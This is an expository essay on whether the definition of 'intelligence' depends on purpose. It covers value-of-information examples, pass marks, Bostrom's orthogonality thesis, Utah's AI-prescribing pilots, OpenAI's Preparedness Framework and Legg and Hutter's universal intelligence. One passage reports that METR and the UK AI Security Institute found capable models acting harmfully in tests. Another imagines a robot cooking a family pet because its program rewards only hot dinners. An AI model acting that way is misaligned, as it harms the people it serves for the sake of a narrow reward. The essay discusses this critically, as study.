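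The value of information depends on what the user will do with it. Alejandro Pérez Carballo's *Good Questions* (2018) illustrates this with two coins, using a method from the statistician I. J. Good. One coin is fair and the other lands heads 70% of the time. A player wins only by predicting both results. With the fair coin listed first, a correct prediction pays nothing for two heads, $5 for heads then tails, $10 for tails then heads, and $15 for two tails. The best bet is tails then heads, which has an expected value of $3.50. Now suppose a reliable oracle offers to reveal one coin's result before the player bets. Although the player is less certain about the fair coin, learning its result is worth only $0.75 on average, against $2.25 for the biased coin, because tails on the biased coin would move the player to the $15 bet.

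Pérez Carballo shows that the same method works when the only aim is to have accurate beliefs, so ranking definitions doesn't require practical stakes like the money in the cases above. He treats a person's degrees of belief as if the person had chosen them, and scores them by how close they come to the truth.

In his example, a coin is either fair or lands tails 80% of the time, and somebody will toss it three times. Before then, a person can ask either whether the coin is biased or how the first toss will land. Under the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, the question about bias is better for someone whose initial confidence that the coin is biased is between about 30% and 60%. Under the logarithmic score, another common measure, the range is roughly 40% to 70%. So at 30% or 70%, two people who care only about accuracy may prefer different questions because they measure accuracy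 differently.

The choice of measure also matters in Davis's game. A guesser whose reward is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the exact number should value the two hints equally, since each doubles the probability of the right answer. The hints differed in value for Davis's guesser because the penalty was the squared error, which makes a near miss better than a wild one. Van Rooy, in *Utility, informativity and protocols*, shows that the general formula reduces to the statistician's ordinary measure of information when the decision is which probabilities to report and the reward is logarithmic. A definition that carries "the most information" is therefore best for someone who reports probabilities and is rewarded in that way.

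Pérez Carballo thinks beliefs should serve explanation as well as accuracy. A true theory of botany seems more valuable than a true count of the plants in North Dakota, even to someone who will never grow anything. His view favours the broad thesis, since the biologist with the crows can rank definitions by how much they would contribute to an explanation.

In his chapter of the collection by Burgess and colleagues, Pérez Carballo argues that naturalness can't by itself explain why one concept is intellectually better than another. A natural property is one that marks a real division in the world, and people who believe in natural kinds might hope to rank concepts by naturalness without mentioning purposes. They could say that "green" is a better concept than "grue" because it corresponds to a more natural property. "Grue" is a philosophers' invention that applies to green things examined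 before a certain date and to blue things otherwise.

One of Pérez Carballo's objections is that naturalness, on a common account, belongs above all to the properties of fundamental physics. The concepts of physics would then be better than those of psychology for every intellectual purpose, which is hard to believe. Another is that a good concept should help explain what needs explaining, which seems to depend partly on what people already know and expect. For example, people want an explanation if three sisters win the three prizes in a raffle, but not if three strangers do. He admits that these objections are not decisive and that he has no full theory to replace the one he rejects.

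### Does the purpose only move the pass mark?

A critic can accept all the calculations so far and still deny that decisions pick out definitions. The critic would say that "intelligent" means the same thing on the planet and in the workshop, and that only the threshold for a yes changes from one decision to the next. That threshold could be how intelligent something must be, or how confident we must be that it is intelligent.

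The payoffs do set pass marks. Let *p* be the chance that a machine explores well. Releasing it has an expected payoff of 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 16*p* − 6, which is positive when *p* is above 37.5%. If *p* is instead the chance that it handles tools safely, lending has an expected payoff of 4*p* − 40(1 − *p*), or 44*p* − 40, which is positive when *p* is above about 91%. In general, the pass mark is the possible loss divided by the possible loss plus the possible gain. An owner who fits a guard that cuts the loss from an accident from 40 to 4 lowers the pass mark to 50%, but still wants to know whether the machine handles tools safely.

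The commenter in the 2013 discussion asked in both cases whether an AI is intelligent *enough*, and the grammar of that phrase appears to support the critic's view. In the linguist Chris Kennedy's influential account, an adjective such as "tall" or "expensive" places things on a scale, and the rest of the sentence, or the situation, sets the threshold they must reach. "Tall enough to ride the rollercoaster" and "tall enough to change the light bulb" set different thresholds on the same scale of height. If "intelligent enough" works the same way, the commenter has described one property with two thresholds.

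But some adjectives can refer to more than one scale. A weightlifter may be fit enough to carry a piano upstairs but not to run for an hour, and a distance runner may be the reverse. "Fit" refers to strength when the task is carrying a piano and to stamina when the task is running. "Enough" implies a threshold on some scale, but two sentences that use it may refer to different scales. The critic needs "intelligent" to be more like "tall", which has one scale, than like "fit", and the grammar doesn't establish that it is.

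The philosopher Delia Graff Fara offers the critic a more careful version of the idea in *Shifting Sands* (2000). She analyses "expensive" as "costs significantly more than the norm", and holds that our interests determine which differences are significant. A $6 coffee may be expensive to a student who buys one every day and not to a tourist who buys one a year, even though the word has the same meaning in both cases.

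Graff Fara was mainly trying to solve an ancient puzzle. Adding one cent to the price never seems to make a cheap coffee expensive, but adding enough cents must. Her answer is roughly that when we compare two coffees a cent apart, the difference is too small to matter to us, so we treat them alike, and the line between cheap and expensive falls between coffees we are not comparing. *Context, interest relativity and the sorites* (Stanley 2003), which disputes this solution, points out that on her theory the content of the vague word stays fixed as someone works through such a series, while the truth of what they say may change. This supports the critic, because "intelligent" could mean "significantly more intelligent than the norm" for both planners and owners, and they could still apply it to different machines.

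MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision* ties the pass mark even more closely to action. Using the example of a new worker at an apple-sorting plant, he argues that vagueness is indecision about where to draw a line, and that an assertion with a vague word expresses a plan as well as a belief about the world. An owner who calls a machine intelligent would then be partly deciding how to treat it. This makes the pass mark thoroughly practical, but the apples' sizes don't depend on where it is set.

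The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

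Rudner's argument applies to anyone who certifies machines as intelligent. The certifier has to choose a level of confidence, and a level that is right for the planet would be reckless in the workshop. Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. They can state how probable a hypothesis is and leave each user to decide what to do. A tester who followed this advice would report a 70% chance that the machine explores well, and the planners would release it without asking whether it was "intelligent".

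That advice works only if the tester can report in probabilities and the user can act on them. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, Katie Steele (2012) defends a version of Rudner's conclusion based on the form in which scientists must communicate their results. A one-word label is an especially coarse form, so whoever has to turn a 70% chance into "intelligent" or "not intelligent" must decide which error to risk, even if they would rather leave that to somebody else.

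### Testing for a reversed ranking

Rudner and Graff Fara establish that purposes can move a pass mark. The critic holds that purposes do nothing more, a claim that can be tested. Suppose one number measures how intelligent each machine is, and each decision sets its own pass mark on that scale. Then any machine that passes a higher mark also passes a lower one. Changing the definition can reverse the ranking of two machines, whereas moving the mark only changes how many pass.

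Suppose the planners and the owner are considering two machines, with these chances of success:

| Machine | Explores well | Handles tools safely |
|---|---|---|
| Rover | 95% | 60% |
| Lathe hand | 30% | 96% |

The planners' pass mark is 37.5%, so they release the rover and refuse the lathe hand. The owner's is about 91%, so the owner lends to the lathe hand and refuses the rover. No single score could produce all four verdicts, because the rover would need the higher score to match the planners' choices and the lathe hand would need it to match the owner's. The two pass marks are chances of different things, so the owner's higher figure doesn't show that the workshop is stricter.

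Materials scientists can get opposite rankings of the same materials when they measure hardness in different ways, an example that Pérez Carballo discusses at length in the volume edited by Burgess and colleagues. One common test presses a steel ball into a surface and measures the dent, while another measures how well the surface resists abrasion. Which of two steels is harder can depend on the test. Nylon resists wear well but dents easily. An engineer who needs a surface that won't dent may therefore rank materials in the opposite order from one who needs a surface that won't wear away, and changing the threshold for "hard enough" couldn't reconcile their rankings.

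Pérez Carballo also thinks "hardness" is a single word, rather than several that happen to sound alike, as "bank" is. Researchers talk about different kinds of hardness, whereas including riverbanks in a list of kinds of bank would sound like a joke. People also switch between tests of hardness almost without noticing, rapping on wood, squeezing rubber and trying to dent metal. So a single word can rank things differently for different purposes, and "intelligent" could do the same.

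The test has to compare rankings of machines, not the choices people make about them. Suppose an expensive prototype has a 60% chance of exploring well and a cheap rover has a 45% chance. Losing the prototype would cost 30, so with a gain of 10 its pass mark is 75%, while the rover's is still 37.5%. The planners should send the rover because they are less willing to lose the prototype, even though they still think the prototype is the better explorer.

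A reversal rules out the claim that only the pass mark has moved, but finding no reversal doesn't confirm it. Two definitions may rank every machine in the building the same way because the abilities happen to occur together there, and then disagree about the next machine.

Pass marks and definitions can also affect each other when a single word has to serve both decisions. With the 90% overlap described earlier, "handles tools safely" was the better single definition, with a total of 6.2 against 5 for "explores well". If the owner fits the guard, an accident loses only 4. Lending to any good explorer then gains 3.2 on average, so "explores well" becomes worth 1.6 in the workshop. Its total rises to 6.6, while the total for "handles tools safely" stays at 6.2. The lower pass mark has made "explores well" the better definition, even though the machines and their abilities are unchanged.

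The critic may still reply that, although the planners and the owner rank the machines differently, only the planners are ranking them by intelligence. On this view, the owner is ranking them by safety and using the wrong word. The calculations can't refute this, because every figure would be the same if the owner had asked for a "safe" machine instead of an "intelligent" one.

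## Is trusting a machine with a dangerous tool a question about its intelligence?

To one participant in the 2013 discussion, the questions about the planet and the laser cutter sounded like questions about safety rather than intelligence, since a clever, effective machine may not share enough of our values to be friendly or useful. They suggested asking instead whether an AI is intelligent enough to research the planet well or to use the laser cutter correctly. "Intelligent" would then refer only to the machine's skill, and its aims could be examined separately.

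A machine with a powerful tool and little intelligence might fail even at its stated goal and accidentally cut somebody. This led to a proposal that the more often a machine does harm by accident, the less intelligent it is. Someone replied that this measured competence or complexity. A calculator hardly ever produces a bad result by accident, but nobody thinks that makes it intelligent.

The retort works against a bare count of accidents, which would rank a calculator above a surgeon because it ignores how much each one attempts. A fairer test would give two machines the same job and vary the conditions. Suppose somebody leaves a sheet of PVC, which gives off toxic fumes when a laser burns it, in the pile of plywood. A machine that notices the odd sheet and stops has avoided an accident by working something out, and that is a fair reason to call it the more intelligent of the two.

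But owners can also prevent accidents without making the machine intelligent. Many laser cutters have a switch that turns off the beam when someone lifts the lid, and a less intelligent machine with that switch may be safer than a more intelligent one without it. The proposal also counts only unintended harm, so burning people on purpose would not lower a machine's score.

### Capability, reliability and aims

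An owner who asks "Can I trust it with this?" needs to know whether the machine can do the job, whether it will do so nearly every time, and whether its goal is acceptable. The machine could fail with the sheet of PVC in any of these ways. It may be unable to tell PVC from plywood. It may usually tell them apart but miss one sheet in 200. Or it may recognise the PVC and cut it anyway, because its only goal is to finish as many pieces as possible.

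Improving one of these can't make up for a serious doubt about another, because the chance that all three are satisfactory is never higher than the chance that the least certain one is. The workshop's owner, for example, had a pass mark of about 91%. If there is a 90% chance that a machine's aims are acceptable, the owner should refuse it, however skilled and reliable it is.

The definitions discussed so far cover different parts of the owner's question:

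| What "intelligent" means | Capability | Reliability | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Yes | Only on average | No |
| Adapts with too little knowledge and resources | Yes, at new tasks | No | No |
| Scores well on intelligence tests | Yes, at test tasks | Only during the test | No |
| Rarely does harm by accident | No | Yes | No |
| Fit to use the laser cutter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

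A machine can perform well on average and still burn down one workshop in a thousand. A system that adapts can also make frequent mistakes, since it will sometimes act wrongly when it has to act before it knows enough. Only the last definition covers aims. Leaving them out would do little damage if we could rely on capable machines to have good aims, as people once hoped educated rulers would.

### Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

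In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. An AI's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and the AI might be brilliant at arranging the world so that it could.

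Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He chooses this definition because he wants to work out what different systems would do, and a system with foolish or wicked goals may still be very powerful. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner, and so very intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

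In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower version. An agent that wants to be much less capable won't stay capable for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. He would prefer the word "efficiency" because he thinks "intelligence" has too many connotations, but he keeps the established word.

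Armstrong argues largely by showing what someone who denies the orthogonality thesis must believe. If no efficient agent could have some particular goal, then a society that badly wanted to build an efficient machine with that goal would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. No kind of training or evolution could produce one either. He thinks these are extraordinarily strong claims. He adds that human goals already range from a saint's to a serial killer's, and that anyone who could build a human-level AI could probably give it any goal that some human has had.

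The main objection comes from moral philosophers who hold that anyone who fully understands moral truths is motivated by them. Alan Gewirth, whom Armstrong cites, argued that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. If a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover such truths and be motivated by them, no agent could be both brilliant and ruthless, and much of the range of agents that Bostrom describes could not exist.

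Bostrom replies that an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully, or could have other desires strong enough to override its moral understanding. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether moral understanding is a separate faculty. A critic can say it would be odd for a machine to master law, medicine and human psychology but not ethics. The critic can add that Bostrom makes his thesis easier to defend by defining intelligence as planning skill, which excludes moral insight.

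The definition doesn't settle whether any agent with enough planning skill would acquire decent goals, though Armstrong's million-year society is a reason to doubt that it would. The owner of a laser cutter would also be lending it to a machine with imperfect understanding. Even if perfect understanding would make a machine good, the machine could be skilled enough to do serious damage long before it reached that point.

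The thesis is only about which combinations of capability and goals are possible. Capability and good aims might still occur together in practice, because developers train their systems towards particular goals. Armstrong says the thesis is relevant to designers mainly as a warning that they must work on a system's goals as well as its abilities.

### Danger from too little intelligence

In *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2017) argues that the real danger of autonomous systems is their "infraintelligence". He thinks people should worry about machines with too little intelligence rather than too much. His examples include a domestic robot that cooks the family pet for dinner and a robot cleaner that comes across a gun. He argues that a machine needs intelligence to foresee the consequences of its actions, know what the law allows, cope with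 surprises and learn what people value.

He is right that good aims are of little use to a machine that can't tell what would satisfy them. But the robot may have cooked the pet because it didn't know that families don't eat their pets, in which case a more intelligent robot would probably have cooked something else. Or it may have known this, as Armstrong's AI knows what the factory owner meant, and cooked the pet anyway because its program rewards only hot dinners. Making that robot more intelligent would mostly make it better at earning that reward, even when that means cooking the pet.

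The family could find out which explanation is correct by asking the robot to predict their reaction to the meal. If it predicts their horror, ignorance was not the problem. A machine needs intelligence to learn people's values, but learning them doesn't make it act on them.

Hernández-Orallo was writing about the near future, and he accepted that truly intelligent autonomous systems would eventually call for caution too. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that highly capable models had acted harmfully in tests (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). The UK AI Security Institute reported the same in October (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*).

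### Deciding without the word

If trust depends on so much besides intelligence, perhaps people should decide whom to trust without mentioning intelligence. *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), by Peter Denning and Ted Lewis in American Scientist, addresses when machines can be trusted by ranking them according to what they can learn. The ranking uses no definition of intelligence. Thermostats and other automatic controls, which learn nothing new, are at the bottom. Neural networks trained on labelled examples are two levels higher.

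A higher place in this ranking doesn't make a machine more trustworthy. A thermostat is usually dependable. But Denning and Lewis report that a few pieces of masking tape could make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. They also conclude that no machine built so far had any intelligence, a claim that is hard to establish without defining intelligence.

Officials in Utah have a more practical method. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

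ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports the company's own account, which differs in some details. In that account, two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, and a physician checks 10% of prescriptions each month in the last. To move up a stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval.

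None of this requires anyone to decide whether the system is intelligent. In an earlier pilot, an AI system made by a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter about that pilot, says officials have to judge whether a company can use AI "safely enough" to deserve temporary relief from the usual rules. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office starts from what could go wrong and demands more evidence when a mistake would be worse or harder to undo. Each approval covers one company, one product and one set of tasks.

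The agreement rate is mainly evidence of capability, while adverse events and the later samples are evidence of reliability. The officials deal with the system's aims mostly by limiting its choices. It can select only from preapproved topical treatments, and it may not treat severe acne. The officials pay more attention to the company's aims. The office says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to human doctors, and the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which Nolla Health signed, forbids the company to sell patients' data.

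If no serious adverse event occurs among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With 500 patients, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. In the first stage, physicians can also stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone, so a clean record is partly due to them. This much uncertainty may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be alarming for a blood thinner.

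Evidence about one kind of medicine may not carry over to another. Doctronic's system could originally move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications before that group can advance, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards another.

### What the critics want to add

Eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, but officials refused because physicians were still reviewing every refill. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine involves judgment, context and accountability as well as reaching an answer.

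Accountability depends on who must answer for a mistake, not on any property of the machine. A patient might reasonably refuse treatment from an excellent system if nobody would answer for its mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a licensed physician to be the prescriber of record and the company to carry insurance or insure itself. An owner who lends out a laser cutter may similarly care who will pay for any damage.

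Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects to the piecemeal approach. He argues for something closer to a doctor's licence, with national standards and continuing supervision, because a single generative model can do many of a clinician's tasks. He doesn't think the model should earn the licence by passing a medical exam. Models may excel at exam questions and still invent facts, flatter the user or behave unpredictably with real patients.

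A licence is a general label, rather like Craig's "reliable enough for almost anybody's purposes". It helps a hospital that doesn't know which patient will come in next. But exam results, like the IQ scores Wang discusses, can mean less for a machine than for a person, so a general licence for AI would need new tests. Utah's narrow approvals avoid that problem, but the process has to start again for each new product and task.

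### When more capability calls for more caution

AI companies often release a model without knowing what jobs people will give it. Their safety frameworks tie precautions to specific capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks abilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and improving AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

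In Utah, a system that performs well gets less supervision, but under OpenAI's framework, a model that performs well at something dangerous gets more. This makes sense because Utah's officials want the system to treat acne, while OpenAI doesn't want anyone to use its models for cyberattacks.

Reliability also matters less for tasks that nobody should carry out. Suppose a model can produce a working cyberattack only one time in ten. A company using it to test its own defences might find it frustrating, but a criminal who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer deciding on safeguards therefore has to take such a model seriously, even though the laser cutter's owner would never lend the tool to a machine that failed nine times in ten.

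### Does anyone still need to ask whether it is intelligent?

The purpose-relative view predicts much of this. Utah's officials and OpenAI have different decisions to make, so they look for different properties and set different pass marks. But they have also found the question behind the disguised query "Is it intelligent?" and can ask it directly. Their success supports the claim that purposes should decide what we measure, but not the further claim that we should call the result "intelligence".

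The participant who objected in 2013 chose the better word for the laser cutter case. The owner can ask whether a machine is safe enough, as Utah's officials do, without anyone assuming that safety and intelligence imply each other. Intelligence still matters, because a machine may need it to handle an unexpected sheet of PVC, but it is only part of what the owner has to find out.

This approach is harder to apply to the planet mission. Utah's officials can describe the task in advance, list the permitted treatments and have a doctor check the first hundred cases. The mission's planners can't list everything the machine will face, and nobody will be there to approve its first hundred decisions. They need to predict how well it will do at tasks no one has described yet, so it is natural for them to ask whether it is "intelligent enough". AI companies have a similar difficulty, since they can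 set thresholds only for the dangerous abilities they have thought of.

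## Can a universal formula for intelligence avoid choosing a purpose?

The mission's planners want a machine that will do well at tasks nobody has described yet. If a single number could measure that ability, people facing different decisions could all use it without first stating a purpose. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the most thorough attempt to define such a number. They wanted it to apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, with one definition rather than a family of definitions that varies with an adjustable setting.

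They start from their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn each part of it into mathematics. At each step, an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the player should always guess one head, but a good player will notice if the coins are biased and change strategy.

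The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*. The symbols mean the following:

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- *μ* is one environment. *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
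- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas most random strings have no description much shorter than themselves.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much.
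- Υ(*π*) is the agent's score.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. They don't know how well a human would do, and wonder whether some learning programs might score nearly as well, since much of the brain specialises in handling human senses. Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can compute *K* for every environment, but a tester could estimate one from a sample of environments.

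### Why the weights looked neutral

Legg and Hutter needed weights because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. They based theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the observations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10. Because simple environments get more weight, agents gain, on average, by preferring simple explanations.

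Legg and Hutter thought these weights avoided a bias in ordinary intelligence tests, whose results depend on a mix of logical, verbal and visual problems influenced by the designers' culture and values. Computation, by contrast, doesn't appear to belong to a particular culture or species, because every general model of it that anyone has proposed can compute the same things. They therefore describe their measure as objective.

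Legg and Hutter claim that some definitions of intelligence are clearly more concise, precise and general than others, but not that theirs is the only correct one. However, the value of generality depends on who is using the definition. It matters far more to someone comparing flies with robots than to the owner of one workshop.

Legg and Hutter also tried to remove a choice about time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at turn 640 and leads after that, so which agent is better depends on how long the job lasts. Legg and Hutter could have added a setting for how much future rewards count, but that would have given them a different definition for each value of the setting. Instead they admitted only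 environments whose rewards total at most 1, so that each environment comes with its own balance between early and late rewards. This removes the setting from the formula but moves the choice into the environments, and the formula's weights determine how much each environment counts.

### How the weights decide the ranking

The effect of the weights is easy to see with only two environments. An explorer scores 0.9 in open terrain and 0.3 in a workshop. A cutter scores 0.4 in open terrain and 0.8 in the workshop.

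| Machine | Open terrain | Workshop | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Cutter | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

If open terrain has a weight of 0.8, the explorer's total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, which makes it easily the more intelligent machine. If the workshop has that weight instead, the cutter is easily the more intelligent one, so the choice of weights changes the ranking and not just the pass mark. Equal weights don't settle which is more intelligent, because both machines then score 0.6.

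No weights could reverse the ranking if one machine did better in both places. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that when the measure covers every environment a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as its rivals in all of them. Take the first moment at which two agents would act differently. Some environment reproduces everything up to that moment, then gives the maximum reward forever after one agent's choice and no reward after the other's. Another environment does the opposite. So for any two agents whose results ever differ, some weights favour one and some favour the other.

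According to the related "no free lunch" theorem, any two methods of searching for the best solution do equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Critics have used it to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their formula, because they don't weight environments equally. This defends the formula well but does little to show that it is neutral. If equal weights would make every method equally good, people can rank methods only by treating some problems as more important or more likely than others.

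In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) draws a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label for broadly capable AI. He argues that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in how often tasks come up can make a system no longer count as an AGI.

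That fragility affects the label more than the score. If an AGI must succeed at 95% of tasks and a system succeeds at exactly 95%, a slight increase in the share of tasks it fails will disqualify it, even though it is practically as useful as before. But if scores lie between 0 and 1, shifting one percentage point of weight from some environments to others can change an agent's average score by at most 0.01. For the explorer, moving a point of weight from open terrain to the workshop lowers the score from 0.78 to 0.774. People who roughly agree about the weights will therefore get similar scores, but large differences in weights can produce very different ones.

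### The computer behind the complexity

The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula depend on complexity, and complexity depends on which computer runs the programs. A computer with a built-in command for simulating workshops would need only a short program to describe one. Mathematicians usually ignore this dependence because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching computers changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the object being described.

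But a few bits matter because each one doubles or halves a weight. Suppose that on one computer the shortest program for open terrain is two bits shorter than the shortest one for the workshop. Open terrain then has four times the weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, as in the first ranking. If the workshop's program is two bits shorter on another computer, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the cutter ranks first.

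Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference computer on which they measure complexity can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference computer was simple, and they found that natural choices made little difference to their ranking of very basic agents.

Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike worked out how bad the problem could get. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment consistent with what has happened so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the highest possible universal intelligence score, but only if its weights come from the same reference computer as the weights in the formula.

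Someone can rig the measure against AIXI by finding its first action and describing an environment that forever gives no reward after that action and the maximum reward after any other. On a suitable reference computer, this environment has 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter also prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference computer. They choose a reference computer that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, such as inactivity, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. With those weights, AIXI would stick to the policy for as long as it expected even a small reward. It would never discover its mistake, because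 it could do so only by departing from the policy. Scored with ordinary weights, it could come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible result. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

These are worst cases. The proofs don't imply that two ordinary computers would give very different results for two ordinary machines, and Legg and Hutter's expectation may well be right for those. Leike and Hutter call their own rigged computers unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a computer natural. Markus Müller tried to answer this by looking at how easily computers can simulate one another, hoping that some would emerge as the simplest, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

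Another idea is to require short translation programs between the chosen computer and a standard one. Somebody must then choose the standard, and the requirement may not exclude much. For example, a computer whose weights make AIXI follow a given policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard computer's programs. Translating in the other direction takes a longer program, but the program is shorter if the policy is simple, such as doing nothing.

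Most people would still reject a computer on which doing nothing counts as highly intelligent. The obvious reason is that its scores wouldn't help anyone who wanted a machine to do something, and that reason appeals to a purpose.

### Definitions that leave the choice to the user

Some researchers have kept the general form of the formula and let the user choose the purpose. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, defines "pragmatic general intelligence" relative to how much weight the user gives each environment and each goal within it. The user also specifies how long an agent should have to achieve each goal. If the planners put most of the weight on open terrain and finding water, and the workshop's owner put it on the workshop and clean cuts, they would get different scores from the same formula.

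Goertzel adds an "efficient" version that divides success by the computing resources an agent uses. Suppose the explorer uses ten units of computing to score its 0.78 and the cutter uses four to score its 0.48. Their efficient scores are 0.078 and 0.12, so the cutter now leads under the same weights that had put the explorer ahead. Legg and Hutter reject such adjustments, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not think it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Even if they are right about the rat, planners who have to power a machine from a small solar panel would have good reason to prefer the efficient score.

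Because a high score could come from one heavily weighted task, Goertzel measures breadth separately, by how evenly an agent's successes are spread across different situations. He doesn't think any single number could capture intelligence as a whole.

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) compares agents by holding an election among environments. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. Alexander defines an electorate as an endless list of environments and a rule for which groups of them can decide a vote. If every environment on the list is a game against a chess program, the winner is the better chess player. A different electorate may reverse the ranking, and Alexander suggests that different electorates might measure different types of intelligence.

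The list has to be endless because of a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Alexander wants a rule that respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options without regard to a third. With finitely many voters and at least three options (either agent may be the more intelligent, or they may be equal), every such rule makes one voter a dictator. If only open terrain and the workshop could vote, one of them would decide every contest alone. With infinitely many voters, some rules have no dictator, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can write one down explicitly. Alexander readily admits that the method therefore can't be used to test real machines.

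Alexander's comparisons also revealed another hidden choice in Legg and Hutter's formula. He compares an agent with a copy of it that stops playing once it has earned a total reward of 1. If environments can punish as well as reward, the copy may avoid a later disaster, but it gives up the chance to earn more. Alexander thinks that which of them is more intelligent should depend on how much risk we are willing to accept. In general, he advises leaving any arbitrary choices that a definition can't avoid as settings for others to fill in.

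Chollet's definition of intelligence requires a different kind of choice, which tasks to include. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as a system's efficiency in acquiring new skills across those tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks were from anything it had met. Chollet makes these allowances because developers can produce skill with enough data. OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota 2* trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, people who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

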